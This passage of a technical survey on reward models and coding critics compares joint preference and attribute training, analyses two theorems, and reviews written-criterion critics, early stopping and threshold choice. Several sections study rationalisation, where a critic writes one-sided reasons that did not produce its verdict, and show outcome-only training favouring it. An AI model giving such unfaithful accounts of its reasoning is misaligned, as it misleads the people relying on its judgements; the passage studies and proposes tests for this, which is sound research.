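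The preference-only figures come from an earlier study of GRM, a method that keeps a reward model learning to produce text while it learns preferences. Borrowing them makes the comparison with the joint model less secure. In that study, GRM beats the preference-only model, but when Zhang and colleagues ran GRM with several weights, it always scored below the preference-only model. Small differences in set-up evidently matter a great deal, and they could explain some of the joint model's advantage.

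A smaller experiment avoids part of this problem because its attribute labels covered answers already in the preference data. Joint training of Llama 3.2 3B on the restricted HelpSteer2 data raised the preference head's RewardBench score from 65.8% to 69.6%, a gain that new text cannot explain. The average of both heads reached only 66.8%. The coding critic has not yet had the equivalent test, in which rubric labels would cover only the records with outcomes.

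Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback preferences and HelpSteer2 attributes. To measure transfer, they tested it on new Unified-Feedback pairs and on two datasets from other sources, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Accuracy is in percent.

| Training method | Preference pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
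| Three preference models combined | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Joint, preference head | 400,000 | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| Preferences only | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three preference models combined | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Joint, preference head | 40,000 | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

The joint model's gain over the model trained on preferences alone was larger on HHH-Alignment (9.8 and 7.1 points) than on Unified-Feedback (3.9 and 4.1 points), but on MT-Bench it was no larger (2.2 and 3.9 points). If attributes mainly helped with transfer, the gain should be larger on both outside sets than on Unified-Feedback.

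GRM needs no attribute labels, yet it achieved about two thirds of the joint model's gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. Any second task that keeps the network from overfitting the preferences might therefore produce much of the improvement. The same doubt applies to the rubric labels that Wang and colleagues used.

### The theorem and its floor

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head alone does about as well as both heads. Let $r_s$ be the preference score of an answer and $r_m$ the average of its $K$ attribute scores, as the two heads predict them. Under the theorem's assumptions, every answer satisfies

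$$r_m(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon .$$

A high preference score thus puts a floor under the average attribute score. The slope $c$ has a simple meaning once the formula for it is rearranged. Let $\mu$ be the average difference between $f(x,y_c)$ and $f(x,y_r)$ over the preference pairs, and let $w_k$ be the attribute head's weights for attribute $k$. Then

$$c = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} w_k^\top \mu}{w_S^\top \mu} .$$

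The numerator is how much higher the attribute head scores chosen answers than rejected ones, on average. The denominator is the same gap for the preference head. The theorem assumes that the numerator is not negative, so chosen answers must score at least as high as rejected ones on the attributes overall, though they may score lower on a single attribute. It also assumes that the numbers in $f$ are bounded and vary in every direction, and that both heads have reached the best fit that unlimited data would allow. The constant $\varepsilon$ accounts for the part of the attribute scores that the preference score does not capture.

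If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an answer with a preference score of 4 has an average attribute score of at least 1, and an answer with a preference score of 2 has one of at least 0. The averages could still be 1.2 for the first answer and 1.8 for the second, so the answer with the higher lower bound can have the lower attribute score. If $\varepsilon$ is large, the bound is below any score that occurs and excludes none of them. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$ for their models.

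The theorem also compares the network's two outputs only with each other, not with what people prefer, so both heads could be wrong about a new answer and still satisfy it. Nor does it show that joint training helps, because it takes the shared network as given. A developer could train the network on preferences alone, add an attribute head afterwards, and get a lower bound of the same form. The proof also replaces the preference loss with a squared loss on the grounds that both lead to the same direction for $w_S$, but this is not true for all data.

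A second theorem does address accuracy. It holds that joint training gives both heads a lower squared error than separate training as the amount of data grows without limit. The argument is that each attribute label carries information about the shared network's parameters. For the preference score, the added information is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(g_0^\top g_k)^2}{v_k},$$

averaged over the training answers. Here $g_0$ and $g_k$ describe how the preference score and attribute $k$ change when the parameters change, and $v_k$ is the noise in the labels for attribute $k$. The sum cannot be negative, so extra labels never hurt in this setting. But the setting assumes that one set of parameters is right for every label and that labelling errors average out to zero. It does not promise a better ranking from a limited dataset or on a new kind of prompt, and the preference head's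 loss of accuracy at an attribute weight of 10 shows that joint training can do harm in practice.

### Applying the assumption to rubric features

The first theorem can be applied to a coding critic by replacing preference with success and treating each rubric feature as the absence of a fault. The assumption would probably hold on SWE-bench, because most of the agent's faults there were associated with failure. In real use, eight of the thirteen faults were associated with slightly higher success. The overall link between the features and success could then be close to zero, which would make $c$ close to zero and give every success score the same uninformative floor. The link could also be negative, in which case the theorem would not apply.

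Rubric training could still help in that case. The formula in the second theorem squares the link between each attribute and the main score, so a reversed feature can add as much information as one with the expected sign. In that formula, the benefit depends on whether predicting the attribute and predicting the main score rely on the same parts of the network. A feature with almost no correlation with success could therefore still help if the critic needs the same reading skill to predict both. This argument fails if the annotator makes systematic errors.

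Chat attributes are much closer to the main label than rubric features are. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences for answers that already had attribute scores. The difference in helpfulness scores between two answers correlated at 0.90 with the strength of people's preference. Helpfulness in this dataset is therefore almost a second measurement of the preference, and no feature in the coding rubric is nearly that close to the main label.

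The same study found no sign that adding the other attributes to helpfulness improves a reward model. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 93.0% on RewardBench after training on helpfulness alone and 92.4% after training on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, a difference small enough to be chance. A model trained first on helpfulness and then on preferences did better, reaching 93.7%, compared with 92.7% for one trained only on preferences.

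### Trait scores in essay grading

An earlier version of the same idea comes from computer essay grading, which researchers have worked on since the 1960s, mostly by predicting one overall grade. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Kumar, Mathias and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict traits such as content, organisation and word choice as well as the overall grade, using nearly 13,000 essays by school students on eight set topics. The last step of the network received the predicted trait scores and a separate summary of the essay, so the overall grade could draw on the traits without depending on them entirely.

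They measured agreement with human graders by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and averaged it over the eight topics:

| Type of network | Overall grade only | Overall grade and traits |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the essay forwards | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| Reads it in both directions | 0.748 | 0.764 |

Trait training helped the second network on all eight topics but made no real difference to the first. The best result only equalled that of an earlier neural grading system. Trait scores had correlations above 0.7 with overall grades, so extra labels that correlate strongly with the main one do not guarantee a large gain. The strong correlation may even limit the gain, because labels that nearly repeat the overall grade add little information. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested on essays about the same topic, so their results do not show whether traits help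 a grader on topics outside its training data.

### Learning the attributes first

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that learns its two kinds of label in sequence. Its developers took a network already trained on preferences and froze it. They fitted the attribute scores with linear regression, then trained a second, small network to decide how much each attribute should count for a given prompt:

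$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y).$$

Here $s_k$ is the predicted score for attribute $k$ and $g_k(x)$ is its weight. Correctness might get the most weight for a mathematics question, and coherence for a story. ArmoRM has 19 attributes and, as in a concept bottleneck, the final score depends on them alone. A coding critic of this kind could learn from outcomes how much a skipped test matters for each type of task, but it would need enough outcome labels to fit the weights.

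ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench in 2024. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues that used a slightly different average, it scored 90.4%, and a joint model of the same size matched it with 20,000 attribute examples instead of 585,000. On newer benchmarks, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion Reward Models* that ArmoRM averages 62.3%, compared with 64.3% for the preference model that supplied its frozen network and 76.9% for a recent reward model of similar size. When they trained their own design on that frozen network, it averaged 66.2% with ArmoRM's attribute data and 65.8% with preference pairs. Neither kind of label had a clear advantage, though the two datasets differed in size and content.

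In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to supply the extra labels, which is closer to the coding critic's situation. They trained Qwen3 models on 95,017 preference pairs and froze them. GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash then scored the answers in 9,400 pairs from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, following a fixed rubric of 25 criteria. The researchers trained simple linear outputs to predict the average of the two models' scores. The table gives mean accuracy over four benchmarks, in percent.

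| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Preferences, then one output for the average rubric score | 65.9 | 67.0 |
| Preferences, then five outputs, averaged | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| Five outputs, without preference training | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Training on rubric scores for 9,400 pairs, without any preference training, improved results more than training on 95,017 preference labels. This supports the idea that a small model can learn a great deal from a capable annotator's judgements. But a single score per answer was enough for most of the gain. Splitting it into five added 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger.

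The five outputs measure partly different things. In a test with 200 answers, edits that damaged one quality lowered the score for that quality most on average, although 12% of the edits that damaged accuracy did not lower the accuracy score. The outputs also overlap. Edits that made answers less clear lowered the compliance score by 0.86, almost as much as the 0.93 drop in the clarity score.

*Multi-Head ProbeRM* kept the network frozen, so the rubric labels could not improve its shared layers. The gain came from ranking answers directly by predicted rubric scores, whereas the coding critic ranks attempts by a separate success score. The single number was also an average of five rubric scores, so the result does not show how well an overall rating given without a rubric would have worked.

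## Critics that write criterion judgements before their verdict

The OpenHands critic predicts success and rubric features as separate outputs, so its success score need not use the rubric predictions. A critic can instead be a language model that writes a judgement on each criterion before its verdict. Each word it writes is added to its input for the next word, so the verdict can draw on the judgements.

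For the word counter, separate outputs might look like this:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| Success | 0.52 |
| Insufficient testing | 0.82 |
| Incomplete implementation | 0.35 |

A written critic that compares two attempts, A and B, might produce this:

> 1. The tool should count "well-known" as one word: favours A
> 2. The tool should return zeros for an empty file: neutral
> 3. The agent should test the awkward cases: favours A
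>
> Verdict: A

The second sample follows the format of STEP-GRM, a written critic for chatbot answers that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. If $x$ is the material under review, $c$ the criterion judgements and $v$ the verdict, the probability of the whole text is

$$P(c, v \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, c).$$

The verdict can depend on $x$ directly, so the judgements may not affect it. The length or style of an answer may have decided the winner before the critic writes anything, and the critic may then write judgements that fit that choice. This is rationalisation, where the stated reasons did not produce the verdict.

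### How a right verdict can rest on wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. People preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but it praised the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. The larger o3 made the same choice and gave three of the four points people had listed.

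A reward for the verdict alone scores these two evaluations equally, and it can favour rationalisation. Suppose a critic's first impression is right 75% of the time. If it makes every criterion judgement agree with that impression, its verdict is also right 75% of the time. If it judges each criterion honestly but not very well, the mixed results may lead it to change its verdict at random in 10% of cases. It is then right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so training on outcomes would teach it to write one-sided lists. If its criterion judgements were more accurate, the changes would mostly be improvements and the reward would favour honest judgements.

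Wang, Liu and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they trained written critics with reinforcement learning. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared chatbot answers and wrote down their reasons, and measured the share of these human reasons that a critic also gave. Outcome-only training lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1%. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

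They then multiplied the reward for a right verdict by a reward for matching the human reasons, so a critic had to get both right to score well. The share of matching reasons rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, a 30-billion-parameter critic was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% with the outcome reward alone. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the critic's verdicts then contradicted what it had written.

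A critic's reason can be valid even if no annotator mentioned it, so a low match with human reasons doesn't prove that the critic's reasons are wrong. Even the best models in the study matched only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. The rise in one-sided praise is stronger evidence of rationalisation, because it doesn't depend on which reasons the annotators listed.

Wrong reasons may also matter when a critic supplies the reward for training another model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two critics with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%. The first critic gave reasons that missed the point in 59.0% of its correct verdicts, and the second did so in 40.0%. A chat model trained with the second critic kept improving, while one trained with the first got worse. This is only one pair of critics, and they may differ in other ways that affect training.

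In these experiments, outcome-only training raised the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% for a critic with 14 billion parameters, but lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, for one with 8 billion. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, judged whether critics' reasons matched them, and had the lowest error rate of any model tested (5.6%), so the measure may partly favour critics that reason like Gemini.

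### Rewarding the judgement on each criterion

STEP-GRM supplements the outcome reward with supervision of which criteria the critic chooses and how it judges each one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues began with about 109,000 pairs of answers for which a large Qwen model had written criteria, judgements and a verdict that agreed with the known preference. They first taught the critic the format using 20,000 of these evaluations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it had judged correctly in two to six of eight tries.

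During this stage, each pair has a reference rubric, which the critic does not receive when it writes its evaluation. The same model then calculates how probable each word of that evaluation would have been with the reference rubric in its input. For each word, or part of a word, $z_t$, the training weight is

$$g_t = \sigma(5\,\Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \ln \frac{P(z_t \mid \text{with rubric})}{P(z_t \mid \text{without rubric})}.$$

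A word whose probability doubles with the rubric gets a weight of 0.97, so training makes it more likely, while a word whose probability halves gets 0.03 and has almost no effect on training. The critic thus learns to choose similar criteria when it no longer has the rubric. The rubric is privileged information, like the user's reply that o3 received when it labelled coding sessions.

A second model, the probe, checks the judgements. It receives the request, the two answers and a single criterion, and decides whether that criterion favours A, B or neither. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples taken from the large model's evaluations and then froze it. The probe does not receive the critic's verdict or its other judgements, so it cannot simply agree with them. The critic's reward is

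$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{criterion}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}},$$

where $R_{\text{criterion}}$ is the share of the critic's judgements that match the probe's. Suppose A is the better answer and the probe's judgements on four criteria are A, neutral, B and A. With a correct format, the rewards are:

| Critic's judgements | Verdict | Outcome | Criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, neutral, B, A | A | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
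| A, A, A, A | A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A, neutral, B, A | B | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B, B, A, B | A | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The one-sided list in the second row loses half a point, although its verdict is right. But because the two rewards are added, a right verdict with no supported judgements gets the same reward as a wrong verdict whose judgements are all supported. Multiplying the rewards, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did, would give both evaluations zero.

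The table below gives results on HelpSteer3, in percent. "Criteria matched" measures how well the critic's criteria agree with those in the human feedback. "Criterion accuracy" is the share of correct judgements on the matched criteria.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Criteria matched | Criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then outcome-only reinforcement learning | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
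| Full method without the criterion reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full method without the reference rubric | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Full method | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Outcome-only reinforcement learning made the verdicts more accurate but the criterion judgements less accurate, so better judgements can't explain the better verdicts. The full method repaired the judgements, raising criterion accuracy 11.5 points above outcome-only training, but it raised verdict accuracy by only 1.75 points. The criterion reward alone accounts for 9.3 points of criterion accuracy and 1.1 points of verdict accuracy. Evidently, either the verdict depends only loosely on the written judgements or the matched criteria often don't decide it.

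Some of the test comparisons may also have been in the training data. STEP-GRM was trained on HelpSteer3, and this test used HelpSteer3's official validation set. When Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) prepared HelpSteer3's preference data for *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, they found that 918 of 1,553 validation examples were exact copies of training examples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues do not mention removing such copies. Duplicates would probably inflate the scores in every row of the table, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the scores themselves.

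On two other benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, the full method with 4 billion parameters averaged 79.7%, against 78.3% for outcome-only training and 78.6% without the criterion reward. The quality of the probe mattered more than its size. An untrained probe gave 78.5% with 4 billion parameters, no better than having no probe, and 78.9% with 32 billion. A trained probe did equally well with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

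The probe judges one criterion at a time, but it learned from evaluations in which the large model wrote all the judgements and the verdict together. If the large model skewed some judgements towards the answer it preferred, the probe may have learned the same bias. Comparing the probe's judgements with human labels for a sample of single criteria would show whether it did.

### Learning from people's reasons

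Hong and colleagues trained critics that write out their judgements, but did not score each criterion separately. They used HelpSteer3's preference data, in which annotators had explained each choice in a sentence or two. During training, a copy of the critic received this explanation and acted as the teacher. The critic learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word without receiving the explanation.

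The explanation often changed which criterion the teacher would name. In one case the critic was about to judge a story mainly on originality, with a probability of 0.83. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and with this explanation the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. In other cases the explanation made the teacher almost certain of one word, such as "readability". Hong and colleagues suspected that this second kind of lesson teaches particular wording instead of the idea behind it. They measured the drop in uncertainty at each position,

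$$\Delta H_t = H_{\text{critic}} - H_{\text{teacher}},$$

and left out the 70% of positions where it was largest. The table gives accuracy in percent for a critic with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Outcome-only | Explanations, all positions | Explanations, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
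| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Explanations helped where choosing the criterion is difficult and hurt in RewardBench 2's mathematics test, where the criterion is obvious but applying it takes work. Judging code involves both choosing criteria and applying them, since checking whether a function returns the right number takes care, and deciding whether an unrequested feature spoils a change depends partly on priorities.

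The selection of positions also mattered. Dropping 70% of positions at random gave an average of 79.6%, and keeping the positions with the largest drop in uncertainty gave 79.2%. Without the selection, the explanations did not improve this larger critic overall.

For a smaller critic with 4 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues replaced the human explanations with detailed rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each pair. The rubrics were 7.7 times as long but worked less well. When training used selected positions, the critic averaged 77.7% with rubrics and 79.0% with explanations. When training used all positions, it averaged 75.6% with rubrics and 77.7% with explanations. Outcome-only training gave 76.1%, slightly better than rubrics without the selection. The rubrics may have worked less well than the explanations because they include criteria that made no difference to the choice,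 while the human explanations contain only what decided it. The experiment changed both the author and the length of the feedback, so it can't separate their effects. It also measured only verdicts, not whether the critic's written reasons became more accurate.

### Predicting the type of error before the score

A critic can base its score on earlier judgements without writing any prose. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built PathFinder-PRM, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. It works in two passes:

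$$(M_t, C_t) = f(Q, s_{1:t}), \qquad R_t = f(Q, s_{1:t}, M_t, C_t).$$

Here $Q$ is the problem and $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far. In the first pass, the model predicts whether the latest step is free of mathematical errors ($M_t$) and whether it is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps ($C_t$). In the second pass, the model adds these two labels to its input and predicts whether the step is good ($R_t$). For a step with correct calculations that contradicts an earlier result, the full output might be "Math: plus, Consistency: minus, Correctness: minus".

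The model predicts the two error labels at the same time so that neither can influence the other. When a critic writes its judgements as a list, the first can influence the second because it is part of the second's input.

Pala and colleagues compared the full design with two simpler ones. One merged the two error types into a single question, and the other learned only whether each step was good. Higher numbers are better.

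| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then score | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One error label, then score | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

PRMBench and ProcessBench test whether a model finds faulty steps. In the guided search, another model proposed eight versions of each next step and PathFinder-PRM chose one. The search gain of almost three points is an average over six problem sets, and it comes entirely from the two smallest. The full version solved three more of the 30 AIME problems and three more of the 40 AMC problems than the score-only version, but it did 2.8 points worse on the much larger MATH set. The gains in finding faulty steps are better evidence, though they shrank to 0.6 and 0.3 points when training used only the human-labelled part of the data.

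The training data also counts a step with any type of error as bad, so when the first pass finds an error, it nearly determines the score in the second. In real coding sessions, by contrast, agents that skipped their tests succeeded about as often as agents that ran them.

The score-only version had no error labels, so it can't show whether the benefit came from learning the labels or from giving them to the second pass. A comparison with a version that predicted both error types and the score as three separate outputs would be the most direct test of whether a critic should use its judgements as input for its score or only learn from them.

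### Written rubrics in coding critics

*SWE-VERIFIER* applies written rubrics to coding agents. Its critic, SWE-Verifier, scores the agent's next action before the agent takes it. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and takes the one with the highest score. GPT-5.6 produced hindsight labels for 30,000 training actions after receiving the actual result of each one.

The researchers trained three versions. One gives a score without a rubric, one writes the rubric and the score in a single response, and one writes a checklist first and scores the action against it in a separate call. In this third version, the first call might produce a checklist like this for an agent about to rewrite the word counter's main function:

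> 1. Must: the agent has found the cause of the "well-known" error
> 2. Should: the change leaves the other counts as they are

The second call would then give each item a score, such as 0.90 and 0.40, with a reason, and end with an overall score such as 0.60.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by agents running on two models. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

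| Critic | MiniMax-M2.7 | Steps checked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47 ± 1.40 | 0% | 72.60 ± 0.53 | 0% |
| Untrained | 76.93 ± 1.21 | 12.6% | 73.60 ± 0.35 | 8.0% |
| Score only | 76.93 ± 0.95 | 0.45% | 73.20 ± 0.35 | 3.9% |
| Rubric and score together | 76.87 ± 0.81 | 3.4% | 73.93 ± 1.03 | 3.5% |
| Checklist first, then score | 77.20 ± 0.87 | 3.4% | 74.27 ± 1.01 | 3.6% |

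Writing the checklist first gave the best result with both agents, but only by a little. It beat the score-only version by 0.27 points with MiniMax, or about one task in 500, and by 1.07 points with DeepSeek, or about five in 500. The percentages are consistent with averages of three runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, the standard errors of these leads are about 0.74 and 0.62 points, so the leads are 0.4 and 1.7 standard errors. With so few runs, a lead would need to be nearly three standard errors to be significant.

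The untrained critic matched the score-only version with MiniMax and beat it with DeepSeek, which makes the rubric's contribution look even smaller. Training mainly made the critic ask for alternatives less often, which reduced the cost. With MiniMax, the score-only version intervened on 0.45% of steps, or about once every five tasks.

These differences in frequency also make the versions hard to compare, because a critic's result depends on when it intervenes as well as on how well it chooses. The researchers could isolate the rubric's effect by having every version choose between the same actions at the same steps.

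The checklist may introduce a bias. In the training data, all the proposed actions at a step share one rubric, but in use the critic writes a new checklist for each action, so it may score two alternatives against different standards. The critic's instructions warn against rewarding an action just for matching the critic's own approach, which would be a form of rationalisation.

*SWE-Critix* judges complete trajectories. GPT-5.5 wrote the training examples by comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then summarising what each agent did, which types of mistake it made and why it succeeded or failed. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from 10,390 such analyses, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based only on its final yes-or-no answer.

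| Stage | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After the written analyses | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Accuracy understates what the second stage achieved. About 66% of the test trajectories were successes, so a critic that always answered yes would have matched that stage's accuracy without recognising any failures. The untrained model almost never recognised a failure, and 9.6% of its responses had no readable verdict. After training on the written examples, it recognised most failures and always used the right format. Reinforcement learning then mainly improved its recognition of successes, and the share of failures recognised rose by only two points.

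These results do not show that the written analyses were necessary, because the researchers have not yet run reinforcement learning without them. They list that experiment as future work. It would also be useful to train the same model to answer yes or no on the same 10,390 trajectories without any analysis, to separate the value of the written reasons from that of the labels.

The researchers also leave to future work the question of whether the analyses are coherent and supported by the record. This is worth checking because GPT-5.5 received the outcomes before it wrote its explanations, a kind of leakage that the OpenHands study avoided. The second stage then rewarded only the verdict, and that kind of training made STEP-GRM's criterion judgements worse.

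### Cost, readability and rationalisation compared

A critic with separate outputs reads the record once and returns all its numbers together. A critic that writes its judgements must also generate text one token at a time, up to 2,048 tokens in the case of STEP-GRM. *SWE-VERIFIER* assumes its own small model costs nothing to run, so its cost figures include the extra actions but not the writing of rubrics.

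Comparing answers in pairs takes even more computation. To find the best of eight attempts in a knockout, a critic needs seven comparisons and reads 14 records instead of eight. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders in their tests to cancel any preference for the first answer, which would double this to 28. Two average OpenHands segments total 76,000 tokens, far more than the 8,192 that STEP-GRM accepted in training. SWE-Critix avoids pairwise comparison by judging one trajectory at a time, but a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank attempts that all receive a yes. A developer would need a finer score, such as the probability of the word "yes".

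A written judgement can point to the evidence. A user can't tell from "Insufficient testing: 82%" which check is missing, but a sentence can identify it, such as a test with an empty file, and an agent can then act on it. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic that goes through 12 types of error, gives its evidence for each and then writes advice to a coding agent while the agent works. After the first stage of training, however, only 29% of a sample of the critic's comments were both correct and specific, compared with 67% for the larger model it had learned from. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague. A second stage of training, which favoured correct and clear advice, improved the agents' results further.

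Separate outputs are less prone to rationalisation, mainly because each has its own labels. If the critic raised every fault prediction whenever it predicted failure, the rubric loss would penalise it for predicting faults that were absent. Training a written critic only on outcomes includes no such penalty, though STEP-GRM adds one through its probe.

Developers can test a written critic for rationalisation by editing its text. They could change "favours A" to "favours B" on an important criterion and let the critic continue from there. If the verdict almost never changes, the judgements have little influence on it. A user could also correct a mistaken judgement this way and get a new verdict, as in a concept bottleneck.

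Developers could use the OpenHands data to compare the two designs directly. They could train one critic to predict success and o3's marks as separate outputs, and another of the same size to write the marks and o3's evidence for them before its verdict. If both trained on the same records and outcome labels, a difference in Best@K would reflect the design rather than the data.

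## Using the critic to stop early, choose training data and diagnose failures

Choosing the best of eight attempts means paying for all eight. With early stopping, the critic scores each attempt as soon as it is finished, and the developer accepts the first one whose score clears a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the agent makes up to eight attempts at the word counter:

| Attempt | Score | Decision | Correct? |
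|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | Reject | No |
| 2 | 0.46 | Reject | Yes |
| 3 | 0.71 | Accept | Yes |
| 4 to 8 | – | Never run | – |

The critic wrongly rejected the second attempt, which led to one extra run but did no other harm. With a threshold of 0.3, the developer would have accepted the faulty first attempt, and with 0.8 the agent would have gone on to a fourth attempt.

Wang and colleagues tested this rule on the 148 mixed-outcome SWE-bench tasks, replaying the eight recorded attempts at each task in 100 random orders. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every critic, but do not say which attempt they return when none clears it. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar rule that returns the highest-scored answer in that case.

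| Critic | Gain over random choice | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Survival labels, outcome-only | +19.1 | 1.76 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-floor | +17.7 | 1.35 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, BCE-round | +18.4 | 1.48 |
| Survival labels and rubrics, MSE | +12.8 | 4.80 |
| Merge labels, outcome-only | +13.7 | 4.13 |
| Merge labels and rubrics | +18.4 | 1.44 |
| Benchmark records only | +12.9 | 5.12 |

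With survival labels, adding rubrics (BCE-floor) saved 23% of the attempts but did not raise accuracy. The outcome-only critic scored 1.4 points higher, but that is a difference of about two tasks, too few to show that rubrics lowered accuracy. With merge labels, rubrics improved both accuracy and the share of attempts saved.

Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to better-calibrated scores, but a critic that gives higher scores also stops sooner. Adding 0.1 to each of the outcome-only critic's scores would reduce its attempts without changing its ranking. A fairer comparison would vary the threshold and match the critics on average number of attempts, as *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does for mathematics problems.

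Early stopping uses 1.35 attempts, and the headline saving of 83% is relative to running eight. But a developer who chooses at random has no reason to run eight, since the first attempt is just as likely to succeed as a randomly chosen one. Early stopping uses 35% more attempts than running only one.

### Checking the early-stopping figures

A gain of 17.7 points over the random rate of 57.9% means that 75.6% of the accepted attempts succeeded. A simple calculation shows how good the critic's rejections would have to be. If all tasks were equally hard and the critic accepted a share $a$ of attempts, the average number of attempts would be about $1/a$. An average of 1.35 implies that it accepted 74% of attempts and rejected 26%. If every rejected attempt was a failure, the success rate among accepted attempts would be

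$$\frac{0.579}{0.741} \approx 78\%.$$

The reported 75.6% is close to this limit. Out of 100 attempts, the critic would have rejected about 24 failures and only 2 successes. If it ranked attempts at random within the accepted and rejected groups, its AUC would be about 0.77. To get the reported AUC of 0.62, it would have to rank attempts within those groups worse than chance.

The assumption of equal difficulty doesn't explain the mismatch, because the limit is lower when difficulty varies. More of the rejections then fall on hard tasks, where the next attempt is also likely to fail. Drawing from a fixed set of eight attempts raises the limit somewhat, because each rejected failure leaves a higher share of successes among the remaining attempts. The AUC may also come from a different set of attempts.

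The results for the weaker critics are harder to explain. The benchmark-trained critic did 12.3 points worse than random when choosing among eight attempts, yet early stopping with it produced a gain of 12.9 points. It went through five attempts on average, so it must have rejected most of them, and the attempt it accepted should often have been the one it scored highest.

One possible explanation is that the success rates cover all 500 tasks, while the random rate subtracted from them, 57.9%, covers only the 148 mixed-outcome tasks. Random choice solves 73.2% of all 500 tasks, which is 15.3 points higher. Subtracting 15.3 from each gain would leave 3.8 points for the outcome-only survival critic and 2.4 for the BCE-floor critic. Three critics would have negative gains, the same three that did worse than random at choosing among eight attempts. This explanation is inferred from the published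 numbers, and Wang and colleagues could confirm or reject it by publishing the success rates for each set of tasks.

### Setting a threshold

OpenHands' *Iterative Refinement with Critic Model Example* raises the threshold from the default 60% to 70% to make retries more likely for the demonstration. Neither value comes with a measured error rate, so developers need to test thresholds on their own data.

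Teams can choose a stopping threshold using past tasks for which they have several attempts and a trusted check of each attempt, such as a careful review. They replay the attempts at each candidate threshold, record the success rate and the average number of attempts used, and pick the threshold with the best trade-off. They then test it on tasks from other projects, because a threshold will look better on the tasks used to choose it than elsewhere.

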